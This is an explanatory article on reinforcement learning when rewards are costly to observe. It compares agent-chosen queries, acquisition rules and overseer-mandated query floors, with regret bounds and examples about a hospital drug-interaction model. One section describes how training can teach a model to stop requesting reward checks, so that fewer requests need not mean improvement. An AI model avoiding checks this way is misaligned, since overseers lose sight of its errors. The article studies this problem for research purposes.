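# Who Decides When a Learning Agent's Reward Is Checked: Agent-Chosen and Overseer-Mandated Reward Queries

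## The setting: rewards that cost something to observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. Its policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Most textbook methods assume that the agent sees every reward.

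Suppose a language model answers questions about drug interactions for hospital staff, and a senior pharmacist can grade any answer from 0 (useless or dangerous) to 1 (fully correct). The model is the agent, its policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and one question with its answer is an episode. Researchers often call the generated text a rollout. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train models that reason before they answer. The model writes several rollouts for the same question, each with reasoning and a final answer. The correctness of the final answer sets the reward, and training then makes all the reasoning behind a correct answer more likely.

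A computer can check answers to school mathematics questions at almost no cost. The pharmacist needs perhaps a quarter of an hour to check each answer, and the model can write thousands in that time. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, describe the same imbalance in drug discovery, where generative models propose large sets of candidate molecules and each validation takes an expensive simulation or experiment. They write that the bottleneck often shifts from collecting data to acquiring rewards.

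### What a query costs

A reward query is a request to have the reward of a particular action or episode measured and shown to the learner. Its price is the query cost, written c, in the same units as reward. If a fully correct answer is worth £50 to the hospital and a grading takes £10 of the pharmacist's time, c is 0.2. The overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the training run, then wants the largest possible value of

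return = Σₜ (Rₜ − c·Qₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward of answer number t, and Qₜ is 1 if somebody queries that reward and 0 if nobody does. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem this form. For long tasks they also discount, so that later rewards and later query costs weigh less than early ones.

The sum runs over every answer, graded or not. An answer that the pharmacist never reads can still harm a patient, so its reward counts in full. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers with an average reward of 0.8, and the pharmacist grades 50 of them, each grade subtracting 0.2. The return is 800 − 10 = 790. Grading all 1,000 would subtract 200, so the average reward would have to rise to 0.99 to give the same return. Grading none would subtract nothing, but the model would learn nothing beyond what it knew before the first question.

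*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer observes any rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this can trap a learner. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far off on the right. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, since the agent receives the coin's value either way. But the agent has to push the button at least once to find that out. A standard learner, which assumes the best about whatever it has not yet seen,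 keeps going to the nearer coin and never observes anything that would correct it.

Training also has to handle the answers nobody graded. It can drop them, or it can fill in their rewards with a reward model, which is trained to predict the reward the overseer would give. Luo and colleagues compared the two on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with true rewards for only 20% of the rollouts. The average score over ten benchmarks was 62.7 when they dropped the ungraded rollouts, 68.1 when they used predicted rewards for them, and 70.5 when every rollout had a true reward. They had split graded and ungraded questions at random from the same datasets, so the reward model worked on questions much like those it had learned from.

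### Where the question came from

The problem took its current form in AI safety research in 2016. That May, Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, published a post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only some episodes. He gave two ways to select those episodes, "random labels" and "active learning".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning that Christiano co-wrote, soon brought the idea to a wider audience. One of the problems is scalable oversight, or how to get good behaviour from a system when evaluating the true objective takes too many resources to do often. That section draws heavily on Christiano's post. In its example, an office-cleaning robot's real reward is a person's detailed inspection of the room. The robot might learn that the answer to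 "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well with less effort. Amodei and colleagues describe an active setting, where the agent asks to see the reward on the episodes most useful for learning, a random setting, and unspecified "intermediate possibilities". They found the active setting the most interesting, but for a first experiment they proposed a simple random one, showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes to see whether the agent still learns almost as fast.

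Neither text assigned a cost to queries. Krueger and colleagues did so in a workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2016, which they posted online in 2020. To simplify the problem, they assume that the reward arrives at once and that the agent can ask only about its current action. The pharmacist fits neither assumption very well, since grades may come back the next day and she could also grade last month's answers. Krueger and colleagues also assume that the cost, c, is constant and known to the agent. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner may observe the rewards of several actions in the same round, including actions it did not take, at a cost of c each.

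### Three possible choosers

Somebody or something has to decide which answers the pharmacist reads, and there are three candidates.

The acting agent can decide when its reward is checked. For example, a model might end an answer with a request for a grade, which is called an agent-chosen query. Whether to make that request is then part of the model's learned policy. In a similar case from robotics, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) presents a robot that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to alert a human operator, based on its own recent progress and the results of earlier interventions. In simulation and in user studies, the robot explored better while sending fewer alerts. It asks for help rather than a grade, but the decision to ask is also part of its policy.

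Instead, an acquisition rule in the training algorithm, outside the acting agent, can pick which cases to label. Zhang and colleagues built one for a fixed store of recorded actions without rewards. Their program fits a deliberately cautious reward model to the labels collected so far, trains a policy on the predicted rewards, scores the unlabelled cases, requests one more label and repeats. A case scores highly if the reward model is uncertain about it and the case lies on a route to situations that currently look valuable. Scoring by uncertainty alone could use up the labels on situations a good policy would never reach. The method builds on *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), which found that the labels worth having are those that keep the agent on the best path or help it recover after leaving it. For language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026)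 steers exploration with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, while people compare the language model's answers.

The third candidate is the overseer. A mandated query is one the overseer imposes regardless of what the agent or the acquisition rule would choose. The overseer can do this without watching the agent. In robot learning, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) contrasts "human-gated" methods, in which a supervisor continuously monitors the robot and decides when to step in, with robot-gated methods, in which the robot requests the intervention. It describes the continuous monitoring as a heavy burden. A hospital can avoid that burden and still decide which answers are checked by sending the pharmacist every twentieth answer or a random sample.

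The literature often treats the agent and the acquisition rule as one thing, partly because "active" describes both. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) write that the choice of whether to query a reward "is given to the RL agent", then call this the analogue of active learning, where an algorithm decides which data points to have labelled. The two descriptions are equivalent for the small problems they study, because a single program picks the actions, queries the rewards and updates the beliefs. When a language model is trained, however, the policy is a neural network, and a separate program written by the overseer collects grades and adjusts the network.

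When the model and the acquisition rule are separate, it matters which of them chooses the answers to check. A request by the model is an action, so training reinforces or discourages it according to what follows. If each request reduces the model's reward by c, or if requests tend to expose poor answers and bring low grades, training can teach the model to stop making them. The acquisition rule gets no reward, so training does not teach it to avoid checks. The rule still depends partly on the model, because it can pick only from answers the model has produced. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' method also uses the current policy's estimates of which situations are valuable.

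The chooser's knowledge also matters. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of deciding when a skilled teacher program should advise a learner playing Pac-Man. The advice concerned moves, not rewards, but the question of who starts the exchange is the same. Under the best rule, the teacher stepped in when a mistake would be serious and the learner was about to make a different move from the teacher's own. After 200 games with that rule the learner averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 with the next best. Yet the teacher's other rules, such as advising at every step until the budget ran out, did not differ significantly from rules under which the learner asked for advice. The advantage seems to have come from what the teacher knew about the game and about the learner's next move. A beginner cannot easily tell which situations are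 dangerous, so it asks at the wrong times. However, the best rule required the teacher to watch constantly. When the learner first called for attention and the teacher then decided whether to advise, the learner did about as well and the teacher had less to watch.

A falling number of requests may therefore mean that the agent has learned the task, or only that it has stopped asking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that fewer human takeovers need not mean improvement if failures go up.

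### Four query rules

An overseer who can pay for about 50 gradings per 1,000 answers could use any of the following rules.

| Query rule | What leads to a grading | The pharmacist's work per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-chosen | The model asks, as part of its policy | However many the model requests, possibly none |
| Fixed schedule | The answer's place in a list set in advance | Every 20th answer, so exactly 50 |
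| Random rate | A draw with the same probability for every answer | A 5% chance each, so about 50 |
| Floor with chosen queries on top | A draw at a lower rate, plus requests from the model or picks by an acquisition rule | A 2% chance each, so about 20, plus up to 30 chosen ones |

A query floor is a minimum rate of mandated queries that never falls to zero. It is random if cases are picked by chance and fixed if the queries come at set times. Some fixed schedules have no floor. For example, an overseer using a front-loaded schedule might have the first 50 answers graded and none after that. The cost c gives the model a reason to avoid queries only under the agent-chosen rule, where the model can save c by not querying. When a query is mandated, the hospital pays for the grading whatever the model does.

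### Bandits, regret and two kinds of change

Much of the theory uses the multi-armed bandit, the simplest form of reinforcement learning. In every round, the learner picks one of K actions, or arms. Each arm gives a random reward whose mean the learner does not know, and the choice does not affect later rounds. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) describes the ordinary version, in which the learner sees the reward of the arm it picked after every round. In the costly version, the learner sees that reward only if it pays a cost c.

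Regret is the reward lost by not always taking the best action, plus any query costs. For n rounds, Krueger and colleagues write it as the expected value of Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ), where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm. If the model's brief answers have a mean grade of 0.7 and its full answers have a mean grade of 0.8, then answering briefly 100 times and querying 50 of the grades at a cost of 0.2 each gives an expected regret of 100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.2 = 20.

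Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which the learner observed rewards and the cases it now faces. For example, the pharmacist may have graded only answers to questions about adults when the children's ward starts using the model. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

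A nonstationary reward is one whose average for the same action changes over time, which can happen even when the questions stay the same. For example, if new guidance on a drug comes out, an answer that earned 0.9 in March would earn 0.2 in June, but a model that has stopped querying its reward cannot detect the change. Krueger and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each arm's rewards follow the same distribution in every round. For such a bandit, the optimal strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then never again.

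## The query schedule an optimal agent would choose

A Bayes-optimal agent starts from prior beliefs about the rewards and maximises its expected total reward under those beliefs, accounting for what it will learn. It queries a reward when the value of information exceeds the query cost. The value of information is the gain in expected future reward from seeing an observation before choosing later actions. This value shrinks as fewer actions remain, so the agent queries early and then stops, which is the front-loaded schedule.

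### A safe reply and an uncertain one

Suppose the hospital's model can answer a common question in two ways. The safe reply always earns a known reward of 0.6. The uncertain reply earns either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. Each query subtracts c = 2 from the model's total reward, as much as two fully correct answers earn. One query reveals whether the uncertain reply earns 1 or 0.

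If the model never asks, it should always give the safe reply, which earns 0.6T over T rounds. If it asks now, it gives the uncertain reply once, pays 2, and uses the better reply in the other T − 1 rounds. The better reply earns 1 half the time and 0.6 half the time, so 0.8 on average. Asking now is therefore worth

0.5 − 2 + 0.8(T − 1) = 0.8T − 2.3

This exceeds 0.6T when 12 or more rounds remain. With 12 rounds left, asking gives an expected reward of 7.3 and not asking gives 7.2. With 11 left, the figures are 6.5 and 6.6. The grade adds 0.2 to the expected reward of each later round, but the query subtracts 2, and trying a reply that currently looks worse loses another 0.1.

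Delaying the query is never the best choice, whatever the length of the run. If the model gives the safe reply d times and then asks, its expected total is 0.8T − 2.3 − 0.2d. Each round of delay loses 0.2, because the model earns 0.6 in a round where an informed model would have averaged 0.8, and the query still reduces the total by 2. The model should ask once, in the first round, if it has 100 rounds ahead, and not at all if it has 11.

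Giving the uncertain reply without a query makes no sense here, because the model earns 0.5 and learns nothing. Krueger and colleagues likewise point out that in bandit problems generally, an agent should explore an action it believes to be inferior only if it will also query the reward.

For any price c per grading, asking is worthwhile when the number of rounds, T, is greater than 5c + 1.5. That means at least three rounds at the earlier price of 0.2, and at least 52 at a price of 10.

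### Why an agent that stops asking does not start again

In the example, a single grade is conclusive. Most rewards are noisy, so an agent needs many grades to tell two actions apart, but an optimal agent still makes all its queries first and then stops. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that does not query in one round enters the next with the same information and fewer rounds left, so the value of information can only have gone down.

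An agent with a plan that begins with a query can start it now or wait one round. If it waits, it earns m, the expected reward of the action that currently looks best, and then carries out the plan. If it starts now, it carries out the same plan and has one round to spare at the end, when it knows more. Extra information cannot lower the expected reward of the best-looking action, so the spare round is worth at least m. Starting now is therefore at least as good as waiting, so if no such plan is worth starting now, none will be worth starting in any later round.

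Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent is optimal. They consider any deterministic rule that decides whether to query based only on the observations so far. If the agent declines to query, it observes nothing new, so the rule gives the same output in the next round and the agent never queries again. This applies to good and bad rules alike, including one that makes the agent stop after two misleading grades. It does not apply to a rule that depends on the round number, such as "grade every 20th answer", or to one that draws a random number in each round.

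Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) cover those rules too in *The Price of Knowledge*. They prove that for any policy, even a randomised one, there is another policy that makes all its queries first, then repeats a single action, and has no more expected regret. For example, the old policy might have the pharmacist grade every 20th of 1,000 answers. The new policy simulates the old one. Whenever the simulated policy would query, the new policy takes that action for real and feeds the grade back into the simulation. Whenever it would act without a query, the new policy only records the action. After 50 graded answers, the new policy picks one of the 950 recorded actions at random and repeats it for the remaining 950 rounds. The expected reward of a random pick is the average over the 950 actions, so the expected total reward is the same. An agent can usually do better by repeating whichever action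 looks best after all 50 grades, since the old policy chose many of its ungraded answers when it had seen only a few grades.

So in a bandit with fixed rewards, spreading the queries over the run has no advantage. An agent can also stop querying while it is still quite uncertain about the rewards. In the example with 11 rounds left, the model never queries, even though there is a 50% chance that the uncertain reply would have earned 1 every time. With so few rounds left, the expected gain from the answer is less than the query cost.

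### How many queries to make before stopping

With noisy rewards, an agent that values one query at a time stops too soon. Suppose the pharmacist marks replies right or wrong and has graded two replies ten times each, marking A right seven times and B five times. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it now estimates 0.67 for A and 0.50 for B. One more correct grade would raise B only to 0.54, and one more wrong grade would lower A only to 0.62. No single result can change the agent's choice, so the agent gives the next query no value. Yet B may well be the better reply, and seven correct grades in a row would raise its estimate above A's.

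The agent therefore has to value whole series of queries. For rewards of 0 or 1, dynamic programming gives the exact answer, but with two actions the number of belief states grows as the fourth power of the number of rounds, so 10,000 rounds produce on the order of 10¹⁶ states. Krueger and colleagues suggest a shortcut called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would need to change its mind about the best action. It keeps querying only while the cost of that many queries is below a chosen multiple of the regret it expects if it commits now.

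Tucker and colleagues offer a simpler rule, which they call Fixed-N. The agent queries the first n rounds and no others, and n depends only on the length of the run, the query cost and a constant K. This K describes the learning algorithm and is not the number of actions. It means that if the algorithm saw every reward for n rounds, its regret without query costs would be at most K√n, or K/√n per round on average. Tucker and colleagues assume that once the queries stop, the agent loses no more per round than it lost on average while it was learning. The total regret is then at most

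cn + K√n + (T − n)·K/√n = cn + TK/√n

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Setting the derivative, c − TK/(2n^(3/2)), to zero gives

n = (TK/2c)^(2/3)

At this n the second term is twice the first, so the bound on total regret is 3cn. The table gives the results for K = 1 and c = 1.

| Rounds (T) | Queries (n) | Share of rounds queried | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 0.19 |
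| 10,000 | 292 | 2.9% | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 1,357 | 1.4% | 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 0.63% | 0.019 |

A run ten times as long needs only about 4.6 times as many queries. If the query cost goes up eightfold, n falls to a quarter. If the query cost is low enough, the formula gives an n larger than T, and the agent should then query every round. For 10,000 rounds and K = 1, this happens when c is below 0.005.

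K is rarely as small as 1. For k actions, Tucker and colleagues use K = 8√(k·log(Tk/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability that their confidence bounds fail. They set δ to 0.5, according to their supplement. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, K is then about 37 and n is about 3,240, so the agent queries 32% of the rounds instead of the 2.9% it would query if K were 1. Anyone using the rule to plan a budget should worry more about K than about the exponent.

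The assumption about the period after the queries stop also limits the choice of algorithm. It holds for two standard algorithms: UCB, which picks the action whose reward could plausibly be highest, and Thompson sampling, which draws a guess from its beliefs and acts on it. It rules out most algorithms that explore for a set period and then commit, because their early losses are of little use for predicting their later ones.

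### Why the worst case grows as T^(2/3)

Fixed-N uses the same number of queries whether the two replies are nearly equal or far apart. Tucker and colleagues also describe an adaptive rule, Worth-it-Width, under which the agent stops querying when it is confident about which action is better or has learned that the difference is too small to be worth measuring.

Suppose a run lasts T = 1,000,000 rounds, each query subtracts c = 1 from the agent's total reward, and the mean rewards of the two replies differ by a gap Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs about 1/Δ² queries to tell the replies apart. If it settles on the wrong one, it loses Δ per round, or TΔ in total. For a gap of 0.1, the agent needs about 100 queries and would lose 100,000 by choosing wrongly, so it should ask. For a gap of 0.001, it would lose only 1,000 by choosing wrongly, but would need about a million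 queries to find the better reply. The worst gap is 0.01, where the agent loses about 10,000 whether it makes the queries it needs or settles on the wrong reply.

In general, the two costs are equal when c/Δ² = TΔ, so the hardest gap is (c/T)^(1/3), and both costs are then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Tucker and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times c^(1/3)T^(2/3) on some problems. Their proof uses a set of coins, all fair except one, which is biased by an amount of order (c/T)^(1/3). A learner that makes only a few observations behaves almost as it would if every coin were fair, so it seldom settles on the biased one. If it makes enough observations to find that coin, the query costs alone add up to a regret of the same order. Fixed-N matches this lower bound in both c and T, and no rule can improve on the exponent 2/3 in the worst case.

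When rewards are free to observe, the worst-case regret is much lower. The agent still needs about 1/Δ² trials to separate two actions, but each trial of the worse one loses only Δ in reward. The total loss is about 1/Δ, which equals TΔ when Δ is 1/√T, so the regret is of order √T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. *The Cost of Information* finds that even small observation costs raise the order of the worst-case regret in this way when the learner also faces varying situations. An allowance of free observations below a critical size reduces the total regret but not its rate of growth.

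Before Tucker and colleagues' proof, *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) had established the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a harder problem in which the rewards may follow any sequence. The learner in that problem may also pay to see the rewards of actions it did not take. In the example with the safe and uncertain replies, this option would save the model only the 0.1 it gives up by trying the uncertain reply.

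Most problems are easier than the worst case. If the gaps stay the same as the run gets longer, Schur and colleagues show that regret need only grow as log T. For a bandit with unrelated actions, each inferior action adds regret proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ², so most of the regret comes from actions that are close to the best (small Δ) or have a high query cost (large c). The growth is logarithmic because the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of queries, while the regret from a wrong choice grows in proportion to T. Increasing T from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and T^(2/3) by more than 21.

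### What the schedule assumes

The plain front-loaded schedule depends on several assumptions:

- each action's rewards follow the same distribution in every round;
- every round presents the same choice;
- an action affects only its own reward and not the situations that come later;
- the query cost is known and does not change;
- the grade arrives before the next action;
- the agent learns nothing about rewards except from its queries;
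- the agent knows how many rounds remain.

The first assumption excludes nonstationary rewards. Even if rewards stay fixed, dropping any of the other assumptions can change the schedule, and in some cases an agent that has stopped querying should start again.

### Questions that differ from round to round

Suppose one question in ten is about a child, and the uncertain reply to those questions is a separate gamble with the same odds and payoffs. In 100 questions, the expected number about children is ten, too few to justify a query at c = 2. In 200 it is 20, so the model should query the first one it meets. That may be question 3, or it may be question 30, long after the model has stopped querying about adults. Each type of question has its own front-loaded schedule, which starts when the type first appears. Tucker and colleagues' stopping argument no longer applies, because a new question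 is itself an observation and can change the rule's output.

Types of question are usually related, so that a grade on one says something about another. Tucker and colleagues handle this with the Delta Max Regret rule. Let Φ be an upper bound on the agent's regret per round, given the grades so far, and let t be the current round. The agent queries if

(T − t) × (Φ now − Φ after one more grade) > c

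A grade that would lower the bound from 0.0410 to 0.0406 is worth up to 2 with 5,000 rounds left but at most 0.8 with 2,000 left, so at c = 1 the agent should request it in the first case but not in the second. Fixed-N is the special case in which Φ is K/√n for every question.

To apply the rule, Tucker and colleagues describe each case by a list of numerical features and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Φ then depends on the possible case whose reward is most uncertain. The agent can calculate how much a grade would reduce this uncertainty before requesting it, because the reduction depends on which cases have been graded, not on the grades they received. Another grade on a familiar type of case barely changes Φ, so the agent does not ask for one. A grade on a case with an unusual combination of features can reduce Φ a good deal, even late in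 the run. The rule is a heuristic and lacks the regret guarantee that Tucker and colleagues prove for Fixed-N.

The worst-case exponent remains 2/3 when questions vary. In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) obtain regret of order (cKd)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of actions and d the number of features. When rewards are fixed and every type of question has one clearly best action, the regret of one of their two algorithms grows only as log T, but its guarantee can be very weak if some type of question is rare. The other algorithm avoids this weakness, but its guarantee has extra logarithmic factors.

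### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, some rewards are never worth a query, no matter how uncertain the agent is about them. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small environments, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it gives, and it has a choice between two actions only at the fork.

In Late Fork, the agent takes a series of forced steps before reaching the fork. It collects the rewards of those steps whatever it does, so knowing them cannot change its decision, and it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the agent first chooses between branches, each with its own series of forced steps. All the rewards on a branch count towards its value, so the agent should query them all.

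Querying only at the fork can save a lot. In a Late Fork with two forced steps and a query cost of 0.5, the agent needs two episodes to try both actions at the fork. Querying every step would take six queries and cost 3, while querying only at the fork costs 1. In each early episode, the best agent therefore queries only at the third step. Across episodes, its schedule is still front-loaded, and after enough episodes it stops querying altogether. Most tasks have some unavoidable steps. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs once in every game.

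An agent that does not yet know where its actions lead may do better to wait before querying rewards. It pays only to see rewards, so it can learn the consequences of its actions without querying. A query can then become more valuable with time, because the agent learns which rewards matter. Suppose the choice between the safe and the uncertain reply comes after nine forced steps, and the agent does not initially know they are forced. If one trial run without queries reveals this, the delay costs 0.2 and could save nine useless queries at 2 each, or 18 in all. Krueger and colleagues note that in some situations the optimal agent learns how its environment works before it learns anything about rewards.

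Zhang and colleagues study the extreme case of this, in which the recorded data lacks only the rewards. They bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound depends on the recorded data, which labels can't change. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would visit, so labels should go there. Those situations include every forced step, where uncertainty is harmless in Late Fork. A rule that follows the bound closely could therefore request labels where a Bayes-optimal agent would request none.

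### Costs, delays and free information

The agent may have a reason to wait if the query cost will soon fall. In the safe and uncertain example, each round of waiting loses 0.2. If the query cost is due to fall from 2 to 1 within four rounds, for instance because a second pharmacist comes on duty, waiting loses at most 0.8 and saves 1. Schur and colleagues prove that the schedule stays front-loaded when query costs differ between actions but are constant over time, though the differences affect which actions the agent queries. They note that people can judge a short factual response with little effort, while a long legal argument may take an expert considerable effort. If the rewards of the two are related, the agent can learn about long legal arguments by querying short factual responses.

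Slow grading makes it more important to query early. If the pharmacist's grade comes back five rounds late, the model has to give the safe reply while it waits, losing 0.2 each round. Asking is then worthwhile only if at least 17 rounds remain, instead of 12. When rewards are noisy, the agent may also have to wait for the first grades before it can tell whether more are worth requesting.

Free information about rewards undermines both stopping arguments, because it can change the agent's beliefs without a query. With ten rounds left, the model in the example should not ask. But if a nurse's remark then raises the probability that the uncertain reply is the good one from 50% to 60%, asking is worth 0.6 − 2 + 0.84 × 9 = 6.16 and not asking is worth 6, so the model should ask. Complaints from the wards or a simple automatic check could have the same effect.

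### An unknown horizon

The stopping argument still holds when the agent doesn't know how long the run will last, provided it knows the chance that the run ends after each round and that chance is constant. The agent's prospects are then the same after every round without a query, so it either asks in the first round or never asks. The model in the example should ask in the first round if the chance is 5%, which gives an average run of 20 rounds, and should never ask if the chance is 10%, which gives an average of ten.

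An agent with no such knowledge can guess a horizon and double the guess whenever the run outlasts it. Tucker and colleagues use a version that keeps all the earlier grades and only recalculates the time remaining. Suppose the model in the example first guesses ten rounds. It does not ask, because ten is fewer than 12. At round 11 it raises the guess to 20, which still leaves only ten rounds. At round 21 it raises the guess to 40, which leaves 20 rounds, so it asks. The wrong guesses have delayed the query by 20 rounds and reduced the expected reward by 4.

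Under Fixed-N, doubling makes the agent query in bursts. With K = 1 and c = 1, an agent that first expects 10,000 rounds makes 292 queries and then stops querying. If the run continues, it makes 172 more from round 10,001 and another 273 from round 20,001. The gaps between bursts get longer each time, and the share of rounds queried falls from 2.9% at round 10,000 to 1.8% at round 40,000. This share approaches zero as the run continues, so doubling does not set a query floor.

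## Whether trained agents follow that schedule

The optimal schedule assumes that the agent can work out what a grade will be worth to it later. Most learning algorithms don't calculate this. If the overseer leaves the choice to them, some never request a grade, and others request one at times that have little to do with the query cost or the number of rounds left.

### Why standard learners never ask

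Schulze and Evans explain why some common approaches fail. An optimistic learner plans as if every action gave about the highest reward its observations allow, and a learner using Thompson sampling plans as if its guess about the rewards were true. Both plan as if they already knew the rewards, which would make a query worthless, so their plans never include one. UCB and Thompson sampling can still choose the actions under Fixed-N, where a separate rule makes the queries.

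Q-learning estimates the total reward that follows each action in each situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, called a Q-value, and does not plan. Suppose the hospital's model can answer a question fully, with or without requesting a grade. Both options earn 0.8 on average and lead to the same next question, but the request subtracts 0.2. Requesting a grade therefore always looks worse by exactly c. The grade may improve later answers, but Q-values leave out this benefit because they depend only on the situation and the action, not on what the learner knows. The learner makes some queries while it tries actions at random, then learns to avoid them, even where it needs many grades to tell noisy rewards apart.

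### Estimating what a query is worth

An agent can instead estimate the value of information directly. Looking one grade ahead is not enough, as the example of replies A and B showed. The mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues looks further ahead. The agent queries as long as

c × m < α × (expected regret from committing now)

where α is a constant the designer sets and m estimates how many queries in a row would change the agent's mind. For a rival action that the agent has queried n times and that trails by an estimated gap Δ, m is 2((n + 1)Δ)², rounded up. Reply B has n = 10 and Δ = 0.17, so m is 7. At c = 2 those queries cost 14. Committing to A has an expected regret of about 0.02 per round, since B may be better after all. With α = 1, the agent therefore keeps asking if more than roughly 700 rounds remain.

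Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic in simulated bandits of 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with a rule that estimates the value of several queries together, a rule that queries round t with probability 1/t, and a rule that stops when its bandit algorithm has narrowed the choice to one arm. The heuristic never quite beat the others, but it performed more reliably across the two costs. The last two rules don't take the query cost into account and sometimes performed badly.

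Krueger and colleagues also tried tasks with several steps, using agents that estimate the value of learning each reward separately and query the more valuable ones more often. These agents did well in an environment where most steps were forced, because they did not waste queries there. In a chain of ten steps they earned more reward than the other agents, but the amount deducted for their queries was larger than the difference. They also queried relatively less often in the early episodes, when an optimal agent queries most. Krueger and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the estimate. In each episode, the agent considered only one possible version of its environment, and in many versions a given reward makes no difference to the best choice.

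### Planning with tree search

Schulze and Evans gave the agent a planner, BAMCP, that would find the Bayes-optimal policy if it had unlimited computing time. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the best average outcome. Each simulation draws possible rewards from the agent's beliefs. Simulated queries reveal those rewards, so the planner can in principle favor early queries that lead to higher reward later.

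BAMCP was tested on a bandit with two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and a query cost of 0.5. With 30 or 50 rounds to play, an optimal agent is certain to query in the first few. BAMCP almost never queried when it had 30 rounds and seldom did when it had 50, even with 200,000 simulations. Its returns were closer to those of random choice than to the best possible.

The cause was a circular dependency between querying and learning. A search tree covers only the first part of each simulated future, and a quick rule of thumb, the rollout policy, chooses the remaining actions. In BAMCP, the rollout policy is a Q-learner that learns only from real rewards, which it sees only if the agent queries. The agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, which requires the simulated agent to use what it learned from them. A Q-learner that has seen no real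 rewards can't do that. After one arm won in all ten simulated tries, the Q-learner was still just as likely to pick the other arm.

Schulze and Evans made two fixes and called the result BAMCP++. First, the rollout policy also learns from the rewards within each simulation, so it can use what a simulated query reveals. Second, the planner averages several rollouts from a new point in the tree before comparing the actions there. The original planner tended to drop a query too early when a single noisy rollout made it look bad.

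With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ earned close to what an agent that knew the better arm would earn with the penalty for three queries subtracted. It did poorly on shorter runs. In a 12-round run, an optimal agent would query, but the query is worthwhile only if the agent then plays almost without error, and most simulated futures contain errors. In a 15-round run, the planner still rated querying in the first round below not querying, even after 100,000 simulations.

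BAMCP++ also learned where to query. In a Late Fork with two forced steps, it queried only at the fork, as an optimal agent would. Schulze and Evans then compared it with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which queries each action in each situation the first N times it comes up. The query cost was 0.5 throughout, and the numbers in each fork's name give its size and the number of episodes.

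| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late5-30 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late5-50 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early5-30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early5-50 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ had the highest average return on the random problems, but First-N overtook it on the forks when the number of episodes rose from 30 to 50. The gap was widest on Early5-50, where an agent could earn at most 50. That task has 250 steps, and BAMCP++ had no more simulations per step than on the smaller tasks, so it was less likely to find the best way to explore. First-N queries indiscriminately at the start, which matters less when it has many episodes to use the results.

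The comparison favours the two simpler rules in some ways. Schulze and Evans tuned the mind-changing heuristic separately for each row, because it did very badly with shared settings. They tuned First-N only on the random problems, but every reward in the tests was 0 or 1, so a single N suited them all. If some rewards were far noisier than others, an agent would need to query the noisier ones far more often.

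### Stopping rules with guarantees

Tree search was too slow for long runs. Tucker and colleagues note that Schulze and Evans tested it only on bandits of up to 40 rounds. Tucker and colleagues compared their own rules with the mind-changing heuristic on runs of 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. In each test, two arms had different success rates, one above 0.5 and one below, and each query carried a penalty of 1.

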